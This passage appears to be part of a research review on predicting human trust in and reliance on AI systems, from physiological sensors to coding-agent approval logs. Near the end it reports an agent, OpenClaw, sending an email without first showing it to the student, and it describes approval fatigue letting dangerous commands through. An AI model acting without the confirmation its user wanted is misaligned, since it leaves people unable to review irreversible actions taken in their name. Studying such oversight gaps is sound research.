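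### Do sensors improve on the task record?

Answering this requires comparing predictions with and without the sensors, as Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) did in *PPTP*. Thirty people took turns with an automated robot arm to stack ten blocks, steering the same arm by keyboard on their own turns. Sensors recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity, and they answered a trust questionnaire after each block.

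The system used a camera to measure the team's performance. It calculated how far each block sat from the centre of its support, gave more weight to higher and more recent blocks, and used the total as a measure of how likely the tower was to fall. A neural network then classified trust as low, medium or high.

| Input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle activity | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Team performance | 73.1% | 63.8% |
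| Heart activity | 77.1% | 71.1% |
| Skin conductance | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| All body signals | 78.5% | 73.1% |
| All body signals and performance | 81.1% | 75.9% |

Adding the sensors to the performance measure raised accuracy by eight points, while adding performance to the sensors raised it by less than three. This is the best evidence here that the sensors add useful information, but that information may not be about trust. The experiment had three tasks of increasing difficulty, and in the hardest one, people steered the arm using upside-down video. Reported trust and reported mental workload both rose with difficulty. The heart and skin signals could therefore have helped by detecting workload, or simply by revealing which task the person was doing. A classifier given only the task's name would be a useful baseline.

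The comparison also covers performance rather than reliance. People and the robot took turns, so the log contained no takeovers or rejected recommendations to compare with the sensor data. Each questionnaire answer served as the label for every few-second window of signals until the next answer. Splitting these windows at random puts parts of the same interval, with the same label, in both the training and test sets. The scores are therefore meaningful only if each interval, or preferably each person, is kept entirely in one set.

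In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), twelve people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. On each of four days, they worked with a different version of the system and rated their trust in it every 45 seconds, for a total of 2,304 ratings. Six types of sensor recorded signals from their brains, hearts, breathing, skin and eyes. A log recorded their behavior, including how many of the system's conclusions they reviewed and how often they agreed with them.

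The researchers held out one six-minute trial from each person's session on each day. A linear regression explained 64% of the variance in the held-out ratings, with an RMSE of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Holding out whole trials is a fairer test than splitting the 45-second intervals at random, but the training data still included five other trials by the same person with the same system on the same day.

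The model could therefore do well by learning each person's usual level of trust. Its inputs included answers about personality and background, and a version fitted to all the data used 14 of these. With only 12 participants, those answers can be enough for the model to learn a separate average for each person, as it could from the participant numbers in the soldier task. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse when they leave out all of a person's data. Errors also varied among participants, from 0.07 for the most predictable to 0.21 for someone whose trust swung sharply.

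Rindfuss and colleagues did not test a model that used the game log alone. The model fitted to all the data kept 69% of the task measures and 27% to 44% of the features from each sensor, but these percentages don't show how much either group improved the predictions. They plan to find out how many sensors they can remove without losing accuracy. A version with no sensors would be worth including, since few people would wear an EEG cap all day for a small improvement.

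### Body movement near a robot arm

People's movements are easier to record than their brain activity, and a robot that works next to people may have to track them for safety anyway. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), 14 people held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. The arm varied its speed, its distance from the person and its pouring height. After each new robot movement, participants compared it with their favourite so far and chose the one that better promoted their trust.

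The model predicts which of two robot movements a person chooses, rather than their level of trust, since someone who distrusts both still has to choose one. The features included how quickly the person reacted, how much they looked at the task, how far their head moved, how closely their hand's speed matched the robot's, and how smooth and curved the robot's path was. The best classifier combined three standard methods and was 84.07% accurate.

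That figure is probably too high. The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so the researchers generated 630 artificial ones and gave each the majority label of the five real comparisons most similar to it. According to the paper, they split the data into training and test sets only afterwards. Most test cases would then be artificial, with labels that often came from real cases in the training set. One of the three methods classifies a case by its nearest neighbours, which is almost the same rule that produced the labels.

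The real comparisons also had the usual problem with random splits, because data from the same 14 people could appear in both the training and test sets. A fairer test would train the model on some people's data and score it only on real comparisons from other people.

The study tested behaviour without physiological sensors, but it did not compare the full model with one that used only the robot's speed, distance and pouring height. If most people prefer a slower arm that stays further away, those settings might predict their choices without any body tracking.

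The results for individuals suggest that new people would be difficult to predict. Campagna and colleagues examined two participants' data separately. One tended to prefer a new movement when they looked at the task more, and the other when they looked at it less. A model that applied the same rule to both would get one of them wrong, so it would first need to learn something about how each person behaves.

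## Advice from AI models: how closely stated trust and acceptance agree

A log of accepted and rejected advice can replace trust ratings only if people who trust an AI model more also accept more of its advice. That relationship is often weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automated systems and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average.

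*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. At that strength, trust accounts for about 18% of the variance in agreement. But the paper also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of its three explanation groups. Differences between the groups' averages could produce both results, but they would have to be large, so the 0.425 figure is doubtful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same numbers but calls the rating "subjective reliance" instead of trust, which suggests that researchers haven't settled what such a rating measures.

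### Trust before the advice, and the decision after it

In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason recorded trust and reliance at every decision. For each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence and made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. Sixty people answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed written cases. The AI was simulated, with an accuracy of 64% or 71%.

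The researchers kept only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. They grouped these by the person's latest trust rating and calculated how often people in each group switched to the AI's answer. The correlation between trust rating and switching rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI.

Those figures are so high partly because they describe groups of decisions, and they can be high even when trust predicts individual decisions poorly. Suppose people switch 30% of the time at a trust rating of 0, 34% at 1, and so on up to 70% at 10. Across the eleven groups, the correlation between trust and the switching rate is 1. But if all ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and a single decision is only 0.25, and someone who guessed each decision from the rating would be right about 61% of the time.

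The doctors' decisions also depended heavily on whether the advice was right. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they accepted 32% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 60% otherwise.

Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 76% chance that a doctor's trust is high after they accept a wrong diagnosis, but only a 65% chance that it isn't low after they accept a correct one. The two comparisons divide the trust scale at different points, but they suggest that accepting a mistake is stronger evidence of trust than accepting good advice. Organisations plant errors in the reliance drills described earlier for the same reason.

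Asking people to rate their trust didn't seem to affect their behaviour much. In a separate comparison on the science questions, people switched in 48.6% of disagreements when they had to report trust and in 49.9% when they didn't. This is reassuring, given the earlier suspicion that repeatedly asking people about trust makes them more critical of an agent.

### An assistant that responds to reported trust

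Srinivasan and Thomason then let the assistant adapt to the latest trust rating. If trust was below 5, it added a short explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. With the simulated AI, the supporting explanations led people to reject correct advice 13–31% less often when trust was low, and the counter-explanations led them to accept wrong advice 10–23% less often when trust was high.

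The researchers repeated the experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table again covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| Outcome | Assistant never adapts | Assistant adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answer correct, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

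Like explanations, making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced their acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

The timing of explanations seems to have mattered, because an assistant that always gave supporting explanations brought smaller gains and made the doctors less accurate. This is better evidence for adapting to trust than the armour experiments provided, although here too the researchers didn't test explanations at random moments. The comparisons at low and high trust are also weakened because the assistant's behaviour affects people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different kinds of people, or harder problems, than those in the other.

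In all of these experiments, the assistant used trust ratings that people had just reported. To replace these reports, a predictor would have to detect ratings below 5 and above 8 from the interaction history alone, for new people. The researchers developed five prediction methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The best correlation with reported trust was 0.51, and no method had an F1 score above 0.50 for detecting low or high trust.

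A method that catches half of the low-trust moments, and whose alarms are false half of the time, has an F1 of 0.50. An assistant using it would miss half of the chances to help, and half of its explanations would be unneeded. That score may be only slightly better than a trivial rule's. If 30% of moments involved high trust, labelling every moment "high" would give an F1 of 0.46. Four of the five methods also ignored whether the person had switched to the AI's answer, which the first experiment had linked to trust. They used only how accurate the AI and the person had been or how confident the AI was.

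How accurate a predictor needs to be depends on how much harm a badly timed explanation does. Running the adaptive assistant on predicted trust would test this directly, by showing how much of the improvement remains.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

A correlation between trust and reliance can mix differences between people with changes in each person over time, as can the pooled ratings at the start of this reference. To detect when someone loses confidence, a system needs the correlation within each person.

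Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked about trust and acceptance separately. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, answered questions about seven short videos and inspected an answer presented as the AI's. After each video, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do if a similar video needed summarising: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

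For each trial, the researchers split the trust rating into the person's average and the deviation from that average. The model then estimated how each part affected the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

| One point more trust | Odds ratio | 95% interval | A 10% chance of full delegation becomes |
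|---|---|---|---|
| Than the person's own average | 14.97 | 7.14 to 31.37 | 62% (44% to 78%) |
| In the person's average, compared with someone else's | 80.42 | 28.01 to 230.86 | 90% (76% to 96%) |

Both links are clearly positive, but the intervals are wide because there were only 392 trials and people chose full delegation in just 48 of them. The larger ratio for differences between people may arise partly because some people tend to pick high options on any question.

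The odds ratios also make trust look like a better predictor than it is. In the raw counts, full delegation rises from 12% of trials at a rating of 3 to 42% at a rating of 4, an odds ratio of about 5. The model's ratios are larger because they adjust for each person's readiness to delegate, which varied greatly. Two people with the same trust but one standard deviation apart in readiness differed by a factor of about 79 in their odds of delegating fully. For a new user, that unexplained difference affects the odds about as much as a full point of average trust.

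The counts show what each choice reveals:

| Intended choice | Trust 0–1 | Trust 2 | Trust 3 | Trust 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 32 | 56 | 26 | 0 |
| Use it, but check | 20 | 64 | 109 | 37 |
| Delegate fully | 1 | 2 | 18 | 27 |

Stated trust was 3 or 4 in 55% of all trials. It was that high in 94% of the trials where people chose full delegation and in 63% of those where they chose to check. The second figure is close to the overall rate, so knowing that someone chose to check does little to predict their trust. People kept some control in 79% of the high-trust trials. The odds of stronger delegation rose by about 22% with each successive video, but trust showed no similar trend. Growing familiarity or tiredness could explain the rise in delegation.

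All of these choices were hypothetical. No one handed over any work, and people could say they would check an answer without having to do it. They also made the choice right after rating their trust, which may have encouraged them to give consistent answers. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording what people do during a shared task, such as which parts they assign to the AI, what they inspect and when they take back control. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, similarly recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and observing behaviour as well as asking about intentions.

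### Why people accept advice without trusting it

The simplest reason a person might accept an AI's advice without trusting it is that they already agreed with it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants almost never changed their answer when the AI's suggestion matched it, though they tended to become more confident. A log would record an acceptance each time, even if the person had paid no attention to the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore define reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own.

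When an adviser agrees with a person, that can also affect how the person treats other advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia teams that gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Rejecting good advice may therefore reflect trust in another source.

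Whether people accept advice depends heavily on how unsure they are of their own answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five questions with an AI assistant and told them the correct answer after each one. One group's assistant argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. This group's average confidence in their own answers to the fifth question was only 21%, and 61% of them still adopted the assistant's answer. Afterwards, they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

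Some of that 61% is guesswork, since people with so little confidence would be expected to change their answer about 40% of the time by chance. A later experiment ended with a question that students had answered correctly with 95% confidence, and only 21% followed an assistant with the same bad record. Telling people how accurate an AI is doesn't remove the effect of self-doubt either. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people with low self-confidence accepted 39.8% of recommendations from an AI whose stated accuracy was 51%.

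Students' confidence also affects which response is informative. When students were unsure, 5% rejected an assistant that had always been right and 39% rejected one that had always been wrong, so a rejection was a strong sign of a bad record. When they were sure, 67% followed the assistant that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong, so an acceptance also became good evidence of a good record.

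When the stakes are low, people are also likely to accept advice without trusting it much, because checking it may not be worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, cites evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when getting the right one clearly matters. For example, they would be more careful when writing an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet. The table-clearing robot's model included a similar assumption about bottles and glasses.

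But higher stakes don't always make people more selective. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from images of block-shaped creatures, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group heard that the disease was life-threatening and had a £4.50 bonus at stake, while the other heard that it was mild and had £1.50 at stake. Median trust was 3.38 in both groups, yet people in the high-stakes group took longer and accepted more wrong advice. Johnson suggests that the hard task left them unsure, and that pressure then led them to defer to the AI. Because higher stakes can make people more or less selective, a predictor needs to learn their effect from data on the task in question.

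Time pressure can also increase reliance. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people assessed pathology samples with AI advice. Their average reliance score rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005), while their confidence in their decisions hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63). Confidence in a decision is different from trust in the AI, so trust may still have changed, but someone with only a log of acceptances couldn't tell whether reliance rose because of greater trust or time pressure alone.

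Some people rely on an AI because no one else is available. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted the AI's reasoning and mathematics but used it anyway. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". If a tutor became available at that hour, the student might use the AI much less without trusting it any less.

### Two users with the same acceptance rate

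Suppose Mira and Tom each receive 20 recommendations from the same assistant and accept 16. Mira trusts it and Tom doesn't. In ten of the 20 cases, rejecting the recommendation means redoing five minutes of work.

| Observation | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (0–100) | 85 | 35 |
| Recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| First answer already matched the AI's | 8 | 15 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 8 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
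| Checked a source before accepting | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Rejected despite the extra work | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A model that used only acceptances would give Mira and Tom the same estimate of trust. Recording their first answers would distinguish them, because Tom had already chosen most of the answers he accepted. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked for a first answer. But Mira might switch often because she finds the questions hard, so the system should also ask how sure she was. Tom disagreed with the AI only five times, which is too few to estimate his trust reliably. Someone with a 50% chance of switching in each disagreement would switch at most once in five about 19% of the time.

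Checking is harder to interpret. In the video study by Chiatti and colleagues, when people were willing to use the AI, they planned to check its work in 97% of trials where their trust was 2 or below and in 76% of trials where it was higher. Tom's checks are therefore weak evidence of distrust. Mira's habit of accepting answers unchecked is stronger evidence of trust, if she had time to check and a mistake would have mattered.

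When a person does extra work to avoid using an AI's answer, as Tom did, the override can reveal serious doubt. Teams in the trivia tournament faced a similar choice, because they could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game. A muted AI could no longer lose them points with wrong answers, but it also couldn't win them any. Teams muted AIs less often when the AIs had recently been accurate. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best, so a team that has not yet muted an AI may already have reason to distrust it.

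Muting also measured only one kind of trust. Teams still saw a muted AI's suggestions on the questions they answered together, so they could value its knowledge while distrusting its judgement about when to answer. Tom's overrides might also reflect a narrow distrust if the ten costly cases all concerned one topic.

### Which of the two to predict

One view is that trust ratings are the right thing to predict, because a person's own report is more direct evidence of trust than behaviour, which also depends on deadlines and self-doubt. Ratings can also reveal doubts that don't show in whether people accept advice. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues didn't tell students which answers were correct. On the last question, 90% followed an assistant that had always been right and 89% followed one that had always been wrong. Yet when students rated how often the assistant had made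 mistakes, the accurate one scored 3.0 out of 7 and the inaccurate one 4.0 (p < 0.01). The accurate assistant was also rated more reliable, at 4.5 compared with 3.9, but that difference could be due to chance.

The opposing view is that reliance matters, because a wrong diagnosis harms a patient only if the doctor acts on it, whatever trust rating the doctor gives. Raees and Papangelis take this view and argue that ratings don't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. They note that someone may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

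Ratings are also noisy, which weakens their measured correlation with behaviour. Suppose that 70% of the variance in a set of trust ratings reflects real differences in trust, and 60% of the variance in acceptance rates reflects stable differences in reliance. A true correlation of 0.66 would then appear as about 0.43, close to the figure from the fact-checking study. Measurement error in both the ratings and the acceptance rates could therefore account for much of the apparent gap between trust and reliance.

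The review can't show whether ratings improve predictions, because it included only studies that measured reliance through behaviour. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also found no agreement on how to measure reliance. Some studies count how often people agree with the AI, which would include Tom's 15 matching answers, while others count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

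Even the switching rate doesn't show whether people follow an AI when it is right. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on ten yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on six, and both people follow it six times. If one follows it on exactly the six it got right, all ten final answers are correct. If the other follows it on six chosen at random, about five answers are correct. Guo and colleagues therefore separate how much a person relies on the AI from how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad advice. An assistant that detects only excessive reliance might make the second person more cautious without making them better at spotting errors.

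For a system meant to stop doctors from accepting wrong diagnoses, the most useful prediction is whether a particular doctor will accept a particular diagnosis. Trust is one input to that prediction, along with the doctor's confidence and the difficulty of the case. Estimating trust becomes more useful when conditions are about to change, such as when checking will become easier or the hospital will bring in a second adviser. A past acceptance rate reflects the old conditions, so a good estimate of trust might carry over better to the new ones.

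An experiment could measure how much trust ratings improve predictions of whether people switch to the AI's answer. Researchers would first predict switching in new people from their past switching, their confidence and the type of case, and then add their latest trust rating. In the earlier study of three AI tasks, people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy helped explain delegation even after the researchers accounted for self-confidence. This suggests that ratings could improve the predictions, but a record of past delegation might already contain the same information.

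## Coding assistants and agents: predicting approval when no one reports trust

Programmers accept or reject AI assistants' suggestions and interrupt their work many times a day, and the software usually logs each response. These logs cover far more decisions than any laboratory study, but they almost never include a trust rating. A model trained on them therefore predicts reliance, and researchers have to work out from the rest of the log whether it reflects trust.

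### Which code suggestions programmers accept

GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, showed suggested code in grey at the cursor. Programmers accepted a suggestion by pressing a key and rejected it by continuing to type. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) predicted these responses from two weeks of logs at Microsoft. The 535 programmers, all writing Python, saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth.

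The best model, XGBoost, used the suggestion's length, Copilot's confidence in it, the surrounding code, the programmer's last five actions and details of the last five suggestions. On programmers who were not in the training data, it was 81.1% accurate, compared with 78.9% for always predicting rejection. Its AUC was 0.780, so it ranked suggestions well above chance, although it seldom predicted acceptance.

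An acceptance in this log mostly reflects what Copilot suggested, although the programmer's recent responses help a little in predicting it. A model using only Copilot's confidence and the suggestion's length had an AUC of 0.71. A model using the programmer's recent actions and the surrounding code, but no information about the current suggestion, had an AUC of only 0.631. Adding the programmer's identity, and testing on new sessions by people in the training data, gave 0.795.

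Rejections are ambiguous too. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, the suggestions that the model rated least likely to be accepted included single brackets and the endings of half-typed words. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that people didn't notice the brackets and were already typing the words, but the log records both as rejections.

The 21 programmers also reviewed their sessions and labelled their state at each moment, choosing from twelve options. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting the responses of held-out programmers from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs lack these labels, and the gain may be inflated because the programmers chose them after accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

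The main model was meant to hide suggestions that programmers would probably reject. On past logs, it could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. But the model would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted, and their formula subtracts too few of these. Subtracting them all gives a rate of about 38%.

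Even so, the acceptance rate would rise by more than 15 points without anyone trusting Copilot more. GitHub later built a minimal version of this filter into Copilot, so a model that compares acceptance rates before and after that update could count the filter's effect as growing trust.

A higher acceptance rate isn't always better for the programmer, either. Mozannar and colleagues used predicted acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show. Once the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the fragment with the highest predicted acceptance ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of 164 problems. People are more likely to accept a short fragment than a complete answer, but the fragment saves them less work.

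### Later predictors and their baselines

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on the developer's history. It used 66,239 log entries from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. A small neural network predicted acceptance from 12 features, including the share of suggestions the developer had accepted over the past week. It was 97.3% accurate, or 90.3% without the features describing the developer's habits. Judging from the other published scores, developers rejected about 90% of the test suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been about 90% accurate. The habit features therefore account for nearly all of the model's improvement over that baseline.

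This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from an existing user's history. It provides little evidence about new users, because Jiang and colleagues trained the network on the first 80% of the log and tested it on the rest, so most developers were probably in both parts.

Studies of agents that carry out many steps on their own often try to predict when the user will intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with an agent that browses the web. Their best model predicted whether the user would intervene at a given step with 85.3% accuracy, the same as always predicting no intervention. Its F1 score for interventions was 0.302, only slightly better than the 0.257 from predicting an intervention at every step. Guo and colleagues report an improvement of more than 60 percentage points over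 the same models before training, but those models had done much worse than always predicting no intervention.

They also left out a group of "hands-off" users because these people never intervened. This is a serious gap for a trust model, because some hands-off users may trust the agent completely and others may not be watching, and no one can tell which from a log without interventions.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about which personal data an agent could share with which tools. They then used a language model, which also received recommendations based on the choices of similar users, to predict 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Accuracy was 66.9% with none of a person's earlier decisions, 77.7% with decisions from one to four requests to the agent, and 85.1% with the full history. Wu and colleagues counted only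 answers of "always share" and "never share", and less settled answers would probably have been harder to predict.

| Prediction | Model's accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot suggestion accepted | 81.1% | 78.9% | new |
| Company assistant's suggestion accepted | 97.3% | about 90% | mostly the same |
| User intervenes in web task | 85.3% | 85.3% | the same |
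| User allows data sharing, no history | 66.9% | 69.3% | no earlier decisions used |
| User allows data sharing, full history | 85.1% | 69.3% | the same |

The models clearly beat the simple rule only when they had a record of the same person's earlier choices. Those choices could reflect trust, but they could equally reflect habit, the kind of work the person does, or how much they value privacy.

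### When automatic approval and interruptions both rise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

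These trends contradict each other if trust is measured on a single scale, since more automatic approval suggests rising trust and more interruptions suggest falling trust. Anthropic explains both as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but once approval is automatic, they have to interrupt the agent.

This change alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approval is automatic, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The overall rate is then 5% if 20% of sessions use automatic approval, and 9% if 40% do. But the gap between 1% and 21% is very wide, so something else probably contributed, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks. Reporting interruption rates separately for each approval mode would help settle this.

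The same pattern in a log can come from people with very different levels of trust:

| Pattern in the log | A trusting user might be | A doubtful user might be |
|---|---|---|
| Approves by hand, seldom interrupts | keeping the original settings | checking every action |
| Approves automatically, seldom interrupts | leaving the agent to work | planning to inspect all the code afterwards |
| Approves automatically, often interrupts | adding details or changing the request | stopping mistakes |

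Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, so the interruption did not reflect a loss of trust.

Users often object to what a coding agent does without interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure in their next message. A model that used only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these objections, so the text of users' messages is worth including.

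### Students who let an agent send an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, measured trust and the wish for approval separately. Twenty computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task they answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5, three of which appear here.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
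|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. People trusted the agent least on this task, but a log of accepted and rejected actions would contain 20 delegated emails and no objections. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

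Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning people regret letting the agent act even when they are satisfied with its work. The researchers think it arises mainly when an action is irreversible and visible to others. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from the quality of the email. Some of the evidence of regret comes from asking students about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation.

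Students also only rated their wish for approval and had no button to press, so the study can't show whether they would have read the email carefully or approved it at a glance. With a deployed agent, a user might show regret later, for example by sending a correction to the same recipient or withdrawing the agent's permission to send email. Logs would need to link those events to the original action.

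### Agents that change while their users learn

From August to December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have come to trust it more, or there may have been less to correct.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the most useful feature was the version of the programming software, which the company said corresponded to the version of the AI model. Removing it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, slightly more than removing the developer's past acceptance rate (6.5 points). Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions, so an update can make people accept fewer suggestions.

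A log should record the model version with every response, along with a measure of success that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the code passed its tests. Researchers could then compare equally experienced people who used different versions.

Researchers can't predict how people will treat a new agent simply by reusing their reactions to an old one. A user's complaint that the old agent saved its changes too early makes no sense as a reply to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead extracts what the user wanted from a recorded session and generates new replies that fit what the new agent does. On 89 recorded sessions, the simulated replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones.

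Kim and colleagues also replayed the sessions with two new agents, one told to avoid the actions that users had objected to and one told to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them did better on 52 of the 89 tasks and worse on 23. Its win rate was 66.3%, counting each tie as half a win, compared with 50% by chance. So the simulated users respond to changes in the agent, but much too unreliably to stand in for a particular person.

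### Dissatisfied users who leave

Suppose 60 users accept 80% of an assistant's recommendations and 40 doubtful users accept 40%. If everyone receives the same number of recommendations, the overall acceptance rate is 64%. If 30 of the doubtful users then leave, the rate rises to 74%, even though the remaining users accept recommendations at the same rates as before.

Anthropic's figures on experience could reflect a similar effect. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the article appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much each person changed.

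A dataset can be missing sessions as well as people. The recorded sessions in *SWE-chat* had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had failed and not been recorded, the true average would be 58.6.

The date of each person's last session, their number of sessions per week before it and any unfinished work would help identify people who left because they were dissatisfied. Others will have left because a project ended, so a short question when people cancel would also help.

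### Default settings and approvals that cover many actions

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. People who had already set their own default kept it. A user who hadn't set one could have approved every command by hand on 13 August and almost none the next day, even if they trusted the agent no more than before.

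For each session, a log should record the approval mode and whether the user chose it. Changing a setting takes some effort, so it is better evidence of what a person wants than leaving the default in place. Automatic review also leaves fewer user decisions to learn from. Cursor, whose code editor has a similar mode, reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user.

Even under manual approval, one click can cover many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. If someone clicks "don't ask again" and the agent then runs 200 commands, a hidden-state filter that counts 200 acceptances will become far too confident that the person's trust is high. Recording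 which click or rule authorised each command would let the model count all 200 as one decision.

People also stop reading the prompts, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that inattention also contributes. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

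The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a model that treated each approval as evidence of trust would estimate that trust was rising as attention fell. The number of earlier prompts and how long each one stayed on screen would help distinguish trust from inattention.

What happens after an approval could also be informative. In *SWE-chat*, users kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in the versions they saved to their projects. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean either better code or less checking. A record of which changes users opened before saving them would show how much they checked.
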